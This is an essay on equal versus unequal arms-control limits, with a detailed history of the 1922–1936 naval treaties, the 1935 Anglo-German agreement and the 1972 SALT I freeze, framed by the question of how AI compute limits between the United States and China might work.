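# Unequal and trade-based limits in arms control, and whether they could apply to AI

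## What equal and unequal limits are

Arms control is the restraint that states, usually rivals, agree to place on their weapons or on how they deploy them. The standard definition, from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in the early 1960s, is "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, make it less violent if it comes, or lower the cost of being ready for it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) criticizes analysts for readily quoting this definition but failing to apply it when they look for models. The definition covers much more than treaties. *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen 2002) explains that a state can take such steps alone and that the cooperation can be implicit. Arms control differs from disarmament because it doesn't have to mean fewer weapons. Two governments might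 agree to have more of some weapon if that made a crisis less dangerous.

Most formal agreements do set numbers, though, and rivals seldom start with equal ones. The United States and China would face the same difficulty if they tried to limit the computing power used for AI, because they have unequal amounts of it.

Larsen's explanation of why rivals limit weapons begins with the security dilemma. No state can be sure that its rival is not after superiority, so each assumes the worst about the other's new programmes and responds in kind, and both end up spending more without becoming safer. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that a gain for the Russians was therefore not always a loss for the Americans. Both wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, to avoid false alarms, and perhaps to save money on efforts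 that cancel out. These shared interests did not depend on trust, and Schelling suspected that the two sides would struggle to reach any real understanding unless they could admit how thoroughly they distrusted each other.

The essay gives a hypothetical in which each side feels reasonably safe as long as the enemy's lead in missiles stays below 2 to 1. Both sides can then be content with unequal forces, because each judges its safety by the ratio. They can stop at a modest level if each knows what the other has, but without that knowledge both may race without end. Schelling warned that no such simple calculation works for real weapons.

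Governments also negotiate arms limits for less cooperative reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 article, distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, at stability, and at advantage. A state seeking advantage tries to limit its rival's best weapons while keeping its own. A government can have more than one of these aims at once. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon in 1969 that an agreement with the Soviet Union could preserve equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best". Negotiators therefore have good reason to check whether a limit that the other side calls equal would favor that side.

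### Three rules that all count as equal

"Symmetric" can describe any of three rules. In an equal cut, each party gives up the same number of weapons. In a proportional cut, each gives up the same percentage. A common ceiling sets the same upper limit for everyone. If side A has 1,000 weapons and side B has 600, A has 1.67 weapons for every one of B's.

| Rule | A gives up | B gives up | A keeps | B keeps | Ratio of A to B |
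|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 |
| Equal cut of 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 2.00 |
| Proportional cut of 20% | 200 | 120 | 800 | 480 | 1.67 |
| Common ceiling of 500 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

Under the equal cut, both sides give up the same number of weapons, but B ends up relatively weaker. The gap stays at 400 weapons while the ratio rises to 2, the point at which B stops feeling safe in Schelling's hypothetical. Two more rounds of the same cut would leave A with 400 weapons and B with none. The proportional cut keeps the ratio and narrows the gap to 320. A can object that it gave up 80 more weapons than B, and B can reply that A still outnumbers it by the same ratio. The common ceiling eliminates A's lead, but A gives up five weapons for each one B does and will want something in return for the extra 400.

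Which of these is fair depends partly on what the weapons are for, so the arithmetic alone can't settle it. If B only needs enough weapons to survive an attack and hit back, it may care only about its own total, not the gap or the ratio.

Delegates to the early United Nations argued over these rules for years. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their armaments and armed forces by one-third. Britain's delegate, Hartley Shawcross, replied that Moscow should first disclose the size of its forces, so that others could judge whether a one-third cut would put them at a disadvantage (United Nations, 1948). Three years later the General Assembly's First Committee debated the one-third cut again, and according to the United Nations (1951) record, two delegates criticized the proportional rule itself. Politis of Greece argued that a fixed percentage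 would not change the balance of armaments, and that imbalance tempted an aggressor with the hope of an easy victory. Kural of Turkey similarly argued that the cut would leave in place the disproportion that caused the mistrust. On the other side, the Czechoslovak delegate interpreted the Western phrase "balanced reduction" as an American bid for monopoly.

In 1952 the United States, Britain and France proposed ceilings instead. The Spectator's *Disarmament Efforts* (1952) reported limits of 1.5 million men each for the United States, Russia and China, 700,000 for Britain and 800,000 for France. Even this "equal" Western plan was a hybrid, since it set a common ceiling for three powers and lower ones for the other two. Late that year, Meyers's *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission*, a report to the State Department, described the Soviet delegation as still insisting on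 a one-third cut.

Each side had picked the rule that suited it. Shawcross had called Soviet armaments vast compared with those of any other great power; a one-third cut would have kept that lead, and a ceiling would have ended it. The preferences were reversed for atomic weapons, where the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union wanted an immediate ban, which amounts to a common ceiling of zero, while the Western powers wanted working controls first. These differences in numbers were not the only cause of the deadlock. The Spectator noted that the Soviet side had tied its proposals to the abrogation of the North Atlantic Treaty and the withdrawal of foreign troops from Korea, and Meyers judged that the talks were returning "little but propaganda benefits".

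A 1951 memorandum in the U.S. State Department files recommended limiting each nation's military and police forces to a share of its population, for instance 1%, with an absolute maximum of one million, and its military spending to a set share of national product. The limit on forces would have favoured populous countries and the limit on spending rich ones, but the cap of one million would have given every country with more than 100 million people the same limit on forces.

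### Unequal arrangements

A fixed ratio gives the parties different ceilings in an agreed proportion, such as the 5:5:3 that the United States, Britain and Japan accepted for their largest warships in 1922. In the worked example, A and B also stand at 5 to 3, so a fixed ratio of 5 to 3 would preserve the same balance as a proportional cut. But negotiators choose a ratio and could settle on 5 to 4, whereas a proportional cut keeps whatever balance already exists. A ratio also puts in writing that one party ranks below another, which a percentage cut does not.

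The last row of the table can also be described by what each party gives up, as unequal cuts to a common ceiling. Both parties end up with the same limit, but the one that starts with more has to cut more. People can therefore correctly call the same treaty symmetric or asymmetric, depending on whether they mean the limit or the cuts. The INF Treaty of 1987, for example, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the Soviet Union had more of them to destroy.

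In a cross-category trade, one party limits one kind of weapon in return for the other limiting a different kind. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* suggests that the United States test China's willingness by offering talks on trade-offs that involve defensive interceptors. The parties don't need a common unit for comparing the weapons. Each only has to prefer the deal to what it expects to happen without one. Schelling thought it "probably a mathematically sound principle" that the more measures a package includes, the more their biases cancel out, so that the joint gain grows relative to any party's competitive advantage. This holds only if the measures favor different parties. If one party is behind in everything, a bigger package may only add to its disadvantages.

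A state can also accept limits in return for something unrelated to weapons. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Egel and Vaynman class this bargain as asymmetric in form, regardless of which side gained more. Linkage is the general term for making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another.

Differentiated obligations are duties that vary between groups of states within one agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members agree not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and agree to negotiate disarmament.

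All these arrangements probably depend on explicit bargaining more than equal ones do. Schelling believed that much of the restraint between Washington and Moscow was tacit, with each side holding back as long as the other did, and that tacit limits have to be obvious, such as no nuclear weapons at all or nothing beyond a certain line. He thought two governments acting separately were unlikely to arrive at restraints that were different but "equivalent". On this view, a complete ban appeals partly because it is somewhat arbitrary, so neither party can accuse the other of having designed it.

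### Verification and breakout

Nonproliferation eLearning's *How to control?* explains that arms control is what game theory calls a collaboration game, in which each party can still gain after the deal by cheating while the others show restraint. Parties use verification to check that others keep to a limit. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the aims of verification as detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Verification and implementation* describes methods that include cameras in key facilities, samples of air, water or soil, and inspectors who watch the dismantling of weapons.

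How much checking a limit needs depends on the rule. For an equal cut, inspectors only need to watch each side destroy, say, 200 weapons. A proportional cut requires an agreed count of what each side had at the start, the figure Shawcross was asking for in 1948. With a common ceiling or a fixed ratio, the starting count matters less, but inspectors have to count all the remaining weapons and be fairly sure that none are hidden elsewhere.

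Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. In Egel and Vaynman's example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons may also learn about other forces there, or learn things that would make the base easier to attack. States that want a deal in principle can therefore fail to find a level of openness that reassures one side without endangering the other. Technology sometimes reduces this problem. Once satellites could photograph missile sites in the 1970s, the superpowers no longer needed inspectors for some agreements.

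Breakout is a rapid or secret move past an agreed limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. The word is most familiar from the dispute over Iran. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) distinguishes a legal sense, breaking out of treaty commitments, from a technical one, reaching nuclear weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it. The Council for a Livable World describes breakout time as how long other countries would have to react.

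Schelling observed that cheating has greater consequences when there are few arms. If A and B each keep 500 weapons and B hides another 100, B has 600 against A's 500. If each keeps 50 and B hides another 100, B has 150 against A's 50. Deep cuts therefore need much closer verification than shallow ones.

Unequal ceilings leave the weaker party less room for error, which gives it more reason to demand inspection. Suppose A may have 500 weapons and B 300. If B hides 100 more, it is still behind, but if A hides 100 more, it has 600 against 300, and B is back at the 2-to-1 line. The weaker party may also have more reason to fear inspection because, as Schelling noted in a footnote, a state gives up a bluffing or bargaining advantage when it reveals weapons less impressive than others had supposed.

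### Four tests of success

People may call an arms agreement a success because the parties signed it, because they obeyed it, because it changed what they built, or because it lasted. Each of these needs a separate test.

Signature is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because states can sign an agreement without showing restraint. They can also show restraint without signing one. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests for some time without a signed document.

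A treaty can also survive a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but Egel and Vaynman stress that the treaty did not collapse, and the two governments negotiated new agreements while the violation was still unresolved.

Whether an agreement changed what states built is the hardest thing to judge, because it requires guessing what they would have built otherwise. Some critics hold that arms control merely ratifies the existing balance, and the ABM Treaty gives them some support. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts how the Nixon administration wanted twelve defensive sites, but in August 1969 got funding for the first phase through the Senate only on the vice president's casting vote. Pentagon officials concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest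 any time soon, and began to favour limiting the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised at home. The treaty allowed each country two. It may therefore have prevented little American building in the short run, and better evidence of an effect would have to come from the Soviet side or from later American systems.

Officials who seek advantage tend to treat an arms control agreement as a temporary tool, useful until circumstances improve. In the ABM talks, such officials insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The Soviet delegation objected, as did American colleagues who thought the clause unnecessary. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

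## Fixed ratios in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 changed what states built more visibly than the ABM Treaty did, because its signatories gave up ships they had already begun. It set a 5:5:3 ratio for American, British and Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the time) and limited France and Italy each to one-third of the American ceiling.

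The three leading naval powers had fought on the same side in the First World War, but all of them were planning bigger fleets. Congress had approved a huge American shipbuilding programme in 1916. Japan wanted a fleet built around eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 it was spending roughly a third of the state budget on its navy. Britain, heavily in debt to the United States, was about to start building four very large battlecruisers.

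### Hughes's proposal

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a complete plan on the first day of the Washington conference, 12 November 1921. It stunned the delegates, according to the Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). The United States, Britain and Japan would build no capital ships for ten years and would scrap 66 between them, removing 1,878,043 tons in all. The United States would keep 18, Britain 22 and Japan 10.

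In his speech, which the Senate printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes argued that rules about how to compete would never end the competition, since each programme provokes the next: "There is only one adequate way out and that is to end it now." He then proposed four principles: the powers should abandon all their building programmes, scrap some older ships, base the limits on existing naval strength, and use capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a whole navy, with smaller warships allowed in proportion.

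Basing the ratios on existing strength appealed to Hughes because it seemed to avoid an argument about what each country needed. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that the United States had taken the fleets as they stood rather than selecting a ratio for Japan. If governments could ask for more on the basis of "general assumptions of national needs", he wrote, they would be back to competitive building.

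The relative strength of the existing fleets depended on which ships were counted. The United States had finished one battleship of its new programme and had fifteen more capital ships under construction. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported that these fifteen would total 618,000 tons when complete and that some were already 60% to 80% built. Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships, and on that basis he put the American-Japanese ratio nearer to 10:5 than to 10:6. Leaving those ships out raised Japan's share. Naval officers from the three countries compared their calculations and found no important difference in the figures. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), they disagreed about whether to count ships under construction at all.

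The cuts were unequal. Of the 1,878,043 tons, the United States would give up 845,740, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928. The fifteen unfinished ships made up almost three-quarters of the American total, so the United States would mostly be giving up future strength, which was also what its rivals most wanted to stop.

### What the treaty limited

The final text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), sets separate ceilings for capital ships and aircraft carriers.

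| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, ceiling in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| As a share of the American ceiling | 100% | 100% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Aircraft carriers, ceiling in tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre over 16 inches. The tonnage totals were multiples of the size limit, with 525,000 tons equal to fifteen ships of the maximum size, 315,000 to nine and 175,000 to five. A limit on total tonnage alone would have let each navy use its allowance for a few giant ships that made everyone else's obsolete, and the navies would have kept racing to build bigger ships instead of more of them.

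The ceilings were the sizes the fleets would reach after years of replacement. In 1922 Britain could keep 580,450 tons, more than its ceiling, because many of its ships were older. Japan's 301,320 tons were then 60% of the American fleet's tonnage but 52% of the British fleet's. The replacement tables reduced the United States and Britain to fifteen ships each and Japan to nine by the later 1930s.

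Carriers could not normally exceed 27,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, though each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons, including from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. The treaty limited new warships of every other kind to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many of these smaller ships a country could have.

There were no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid a ship's keel and when it finished the ship, and to report the ship's dimensions and displacement. These reports were enough to count capital ships, which took years to build in known shipyards. Their weight was harder to check because the treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel, which only the owner could easily know.

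The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless one of the five countries gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them.

### How Japan came down from 70% to 60%

Japanese naval planners had settled on 70% of American tonnage well before the conference. They assumed that an American fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the strength of the defending fleet. If Japan had 70%, the United States would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, just short of what it needed. At 60%, it would have 1.67 times as much. On this reasoning, Japan could defend itself at 70% but not at 60%, although the rule of thumb was much less exact than these figures.

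Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, repeated the claim to 70% but said he didn't want to argue it on technical grounds. His difficulty was with opinion at home, and he asked how he could justify conceding 60% to his own people. Part of the minutes of his talks with Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, at the start of December 1921 survives in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936.

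Kato had good reasons to want a deal anyway. Without one, Japan would have to race against the United States, which had a much larger economy and a building programme well under way, and Japan would probably fall further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Kato saw how mutual limits could help Japan by shrinking the American fleet too. The prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, also wanted to spend the money on things other than the navy. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him telling the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future".

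Kato asked for two things that would make the 60% ratio easier to defend. One was to keep the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes wanted to scrap because he considered it unfinished. Kato replied that the ship had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just entered service. Schoolchildren had given money towards its construction, and destroying it would have been a very public humiliation. Japan kept Mutsu and gave up the much older Settsu.

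The other powers then wanted compensation. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* explains that the United States completed the Colorado and the West Virginia to preserve the 5:5:3 ratio. Britain received the right to build two new battleships. Both countries scrapped older ships in exchange, but the overall ceilings still rose 5% above Hughes's original figures, which The Spectator (1921) had reported as 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. One exception for Japan had led to four more modern battleships elsewhere, though it improved Japan's position among the newest ships. The treaty's tables list three ships each for the United States and Britain, and two for Japan, that came after the battle of Jutland in 1916.

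Kato's second request, a halt to fortification in the Pacific, became Article XIX. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in specified island territories and to add nothing to their repair facilities or coastal defences there. The restriction covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians for the United States, and Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Ryukyus for Japan. Kato had wanted Hawaii included, but the ban excluded both Hawaii and the coasts of the American mainland. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and British islands east of 110 degrees longitude, so Britain could still build a major base at Singapore.

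Japan accepted fewer ships in return for its rivals having fewer places from which to use theirs, which was a trade across categories within a fixed ratio. A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards within reach, and the American fleet would have none in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest's article, the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in its own region despite the inferior ratio. That fits the reasoning behind the 70% demand, since an attacker's ships are less effective when they must fight thousands of miles from a dockyard.

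Hughes had first suggested that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and that the other could then end the whole naval agreement. He worried that Americans would not accept a direct restriction on defending their own territory. In the end he gave up relatively little, because he believed Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. According to the American record from 1936, Admiral Standley observed that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, which supports Hughes's view.

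Linkage also mattered, because Hughes agreed to the standstill only on the condition that Japan accept his naval plan and join the Four-Power Treaty. In that treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific islands, and Japan's alliance with Britain ended. Foreign Minister Uchida told the Privy Council, the body that advised the emperor, that the other three powers would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reports that Uchida had taken the ratio out of the hands of the naval experts so that the government could settle it on broader grounds than percentages.

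American negotiators also knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. A small codebreaking bureau in New York under Herbert Yardley had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. In a telegram of 28 November, the Japanese government told its delegates to try for 65% if they could not get 70%, and to accept 60% only if necessary, with a guarantee on Pacific fortifications. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the United States out-negotiated Japan.

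The intercepts probably explain less of the 60% figure than that description suggests. Hughes had already called 10:6 essential in his November telegram to Tokyo, before the Japanese government sent its fallback instructions. The intercepts gave him confidence that he could refuse 65% without breaking up the conference. They can't explain why Tokyo preferred a deal at 60% to no deal, and the terms it got for accepting 60% were close to those in its own instructions.

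France and Italy received their ratio later and with less bargaining. According to the American commentary in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), France was most concerned with protecting its military power on land against Germany. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the relative importance of the parties' maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

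### What stopped and what moved

The United States scrapped or converted thirteen capital ships it had begun, and Japan and Britain cancelled most of their new programmes. Apart from the two battleships the treaty allowed Britain, none of the three countries laid down another capital ship until 1937. Some of this might have happened without a treaty. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the full 1916 programme, and Britain and Japan were short of money. Still, governments seldom abandon partly built battleships while their rivals keep building, and it is hard to imagine all three doing so within a few months without an agreement.

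Navies shifted money and designers to the types of ship that the treaty left unlimited in number. The conference had tried to limit these too. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused, and Britain then declined to limit the number of cruisers, which it would need to hunt submarines. Cruisers were fast ships, smaller than battleships, that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked trade. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies quickly adopted those maximums as the standard design. The new ships were larger and more expensive than most cruisers of the First World War, but each navy felt it had to match the best ship that the rules allowed.

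The definitions also left gaps. A carrier counted against the ceiling only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryujo to weigh less. The 1922 treaty also let countries build large carriers from hulls that would otherwise have been scrapped. The United States converted two battlecruisers into the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted two ships from its cancelled fleet into the Akagi and the Kaga. All four were among the most powerful carriers in the world by 1941, when the two Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

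### Cruisers at Geneva and London

President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in June 1927 to extend limits to cruisers and other smaller warships. France and Italy declined to take part. The United States wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio again. Britain did not object in principle to equality with the Americans, but the two governments could not agree on what equal cruiser fleets would look like.

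Britain said it needed at least 70 cruisers to protect shipping routes around the world. It wanted only a few with 8-inch guns and the rest smaller, with 6-inch guns. The United States had few overseas bases and a wide ocean to cross, so it preferred large ships with long range. It proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for each country. Within 300,000 tons, the United States could build thirty ships of 10,000 tons, but Britain's seventy would have had to average under 4,300. A British fleet of fifteen 10,000-ton cruisers and fifty-five of 7,500 tons would have totaled 562,500 tons, far more than the American delegation would match.

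An agreement on equal numbers would have favoured Britain's design, and equal tonnage would have favoured the American one. Limiting all new cruisers to 6-inch guns would also have helped Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet. The Washington treaty allowed governments to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime so that they could carry 6-inch guns in war, and armed British liners would have been more useful against cruisers with guns of the same size. The conference broke up in August without a treaty. Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers in early 1929.

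Later that year Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald and President Hoover settled most of the difference themselves before calling another conference. Britain reduced its requirement from 70 cruisers to 50, and the two governments stopped looking for one measure of equality. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into two types by gun size, with the line at 6.1 inches, and allowed each country more of the type it wanted.

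| Ceiling in tons, end of 1936 | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The treaty allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers to Britain's fifteen, and allowed Britain 48,700 more tons of light cruisers. The United States could also build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers, which were 10,000 tons apiece. If it did this for all three, its cruiser total would be 338,998 tons and Britain's would be 339,000. The negotiators had valued a ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light cruiser, and at that exchange rate the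 two cruiser fleets were equal.

Japan came to London asking again for 70% and denying that Washington had set a precedent. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that in 1929 the Japanese ambassador told the American Secretary of State that Japan's delegates had never committed themselves to a ratio for smaller ships. Documents collected by Aberystwyth University show that the dispute took nearly two months to settle and that British codebreakers were reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation.

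The compromise gave Japan almost exactly 70% of American tonnage overall and equality in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which its navy valued most. As a concession, the Americans agreed to stagger their last three heavy cruisers so that none would be complete before 1936. Until then Japan would have 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers to America's 150,000, or 72%. Article 1 of the treaty (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) also extended the pause in capital-ship building through 1936. Britain agreed to remove five capital ships early, the United States three and Japan one, leaving them with 15, 15 and 9.

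France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits. Italy demanded equality with France, which France refused because it had coasts on two seas and a larger empire. Their absence worried Britain, so the treaty allowed the three parties to exceed their limits if another country's warship building threatened them.

### Japan's exit

In relative naval strength, Japan had done well in London. Congress did not authorise building up to the American limits until 1934, while Japan built close to its limits, so Japan's actual strength relative to the United States was greater than the treaty percentages. But the ratio was also a public statement of rank, and naval officers who had opposed the 60% ratio in 1921 now had more influence. The naval general staff accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi of overriding its authority by signing. An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died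 the next year. In 1931 Yardley published an account of his codebreaking, from which Japanese readers learned that the Americans had known Japan's final offer at the Washington conference in advance.

Japan also tested the limits it still accepted. It declared its new Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight, and gave each one fifteen 6.1-inch guns so that they counted as light cruisers. It designed the mountings so that 8-inch guns could replace them, and made the change after the treaties ended. The London treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan packed so many weapons onto small torpedo boats that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934. Italy also misreported displacement. When its cruiser Gorizia needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, British dockyard staff found that the ship displaced well over 10,000 tons.

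*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that Foreign Minister Hirota Koki told the Diet he doubted whether it was "rational to limit naval strength by ratios". Japan instead proposed a "common upper limit", set as low as possible. Every major navy would also give up or sharply reduce the ships most useful for attack, such as battleships and carriers.

The proposed limits were formally equal but would have greatly changed the naval balance. The United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had possessions around the world, while Japan could concentrate its fleet near home. Equal totals would have made Japan much stronger than either of them in the western Pacific, where Article XIX had already restricted their bases. American and British negotiators answered that the existing ratios gave equal security, since each country could defend its own waters but could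 not easily attack another's. Japan replied that the ratios left it permanently inferior and unable to stop the two from acting together.

Hirota also said privately that Japan had no intention of building a fleet equal to the British or American one. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that he told Neville he wanted the 1922 treaty to expire but hoped for an understanding to prevent a race. If he meant it, the dispute was over recognition, and the two sides might have agreed that Japan had a right to equality but would promise not to use it. The navy's plans make that interpretation hard to accept. In 1934 its staff asked for designs that became the Yamato class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Japan could not build as many ships as the Americans, so it hoped to beat them with more powerful ships that the treaty's size limits prohibited.

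Talks in London reached deadlock in late 1934. Time's *International Words of Warning* reported that the emperor had approved a draft denunciation of the treaty and sent it to the Privy Council. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. It remained legally bound until then, and in December 1935 it attended another conference to argue again for a common upper limit. The Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936 after the other countries rejected the proposal. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses Japan's exit as a warning against formal limits on AI.

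The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. In its preamble (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), they promised to limit naval armament and exchange information on construction. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships but set no ratios or total tonnages. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and reduced the limit on their guns to 14 inches, which would return to 16 if Japan did not agree. Japan refused, and would not disclose what it was building. In 1938 the three countries raised the limit on battleship size to 45,000 tons.

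Britain also suggested keeping Article XIX as a separate agreement, and American officials discussed the idea in 1936. Norman Davis, who had led the delegation in London, objected that the fortification clause was part of a set of commitments, several of which Japan had already broken. An adviser pointed out that the United States had agreed to the clause largely as a concession to Japan, in return for limits on ships. Renewing it alone would continue the concession after those limits had ended. The officials decided against discussing a renewal, even though the army thought the Philippines indefensible and nobody at the meeting proposed to fortify them.

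Ending the ratios didn't give Japan equality. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law, more than four times the capital-ship tonnage Japan had held under the treaty. Kato had judged in 1921 that a 60% limit was better than a race against American industry, and he turned out to be largely right. Japan's naval leaders knew how much the Americans were building, and by 1941 some of them treated it as a reason to go to war before the new ships were ready.

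### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

While the Pacific ratio was ending, Britain accepted a new one in Europe. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small navy without submarines, but in March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits. He then offered to keep the German fleet at 35% of Britain's. The two governments agreed to this in an exchange of notes on 18 June 1935.

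The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 limited Germany's fleet to 35% of British tonnage. Unlike the Washington treaty, it set no fixed tonnage, so Germany's allowance would rise whenever Britain built more. The 35% limit applied to the whole fleet and, in principle, to each type of ship. Submarines were the main exception. Within its overall allowance, Germany could have up to 45% of British submarine tonnage, or up to 100% if it decided that circumstances required it, after a friendly discussion with Britain.

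British officials compared Germany's offer to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's with an unlimited German fleet, because they no longer expected to enforce the Versailles limits. Britain had failed to get Germany to accept any such ratio before 1914, and this one would leave Britain enough ships to send a fleet to the Far East if Japan threatened war. Hitler gained British consent to rearmament that Versailles prohibited, and he hoped for a wider understanding with London. Germany gave up little in return, because its shipyards could not have built a much larger fleet for several years. Britain had not obtained French consent, and France resented the agreement.

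German surface tonnage remained below 35% of Britain's until the war. This is weak evidence that the limit restrained Germany, since shortages of steel, labour and dockyard space would have had much the same effect. Germany also understated the size of its ships, declaring the Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it was over 41,000. In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to equality with Britain in submarines. The following month Hitler approved Plan Z, a building programme for the 1940s that included six battleships of more than 50,000 tons each. The programme would have broken the 35% limit unless Britain had built on a similar scale.

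The notes described the ratio as permanent and contained no procedure for ending it. Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain promised to defend Poland. He gave no notice period and claimed that a British policy of encirclement had removed his basis for accepting the limit.

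## Ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons since 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted unequal ceilings on nuclear missiles in 1972, without stating a ratio. The Interim Agreement from their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) stopped both countries from building more launchers, so the Soviet Union had the higher ceiling because it had more launchers. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May, alongside the ABM Treaty.

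### The freeze of 1972

The 1972 Interim Agreement limited silos on land and missile tubes in submarines, but not warheads or bombers. Neither country could start building new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), does not give the number of silos, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the frozen totals at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

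The agreement was tighter than its submarine ceilings suggest, because neither country could use them to increase its total number of launchers. Counting boats under construction, the United States had 656 tubes and the Soviet Union 740, and each could add a tube only by retiring an older launcher. To reach its ceiling of 710 tubes, the United States would have had to retire 54 old silos, which would have kept its total at 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could reach its ceiling of 950 by retiring 210 older launchers, for a total of about 2,358. The two countries therefore froze a ratio of almost 1.4 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour.

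Each government used satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers. A freeze suited this method because any new silo would be a violation, so neither side had to declare how many it had.

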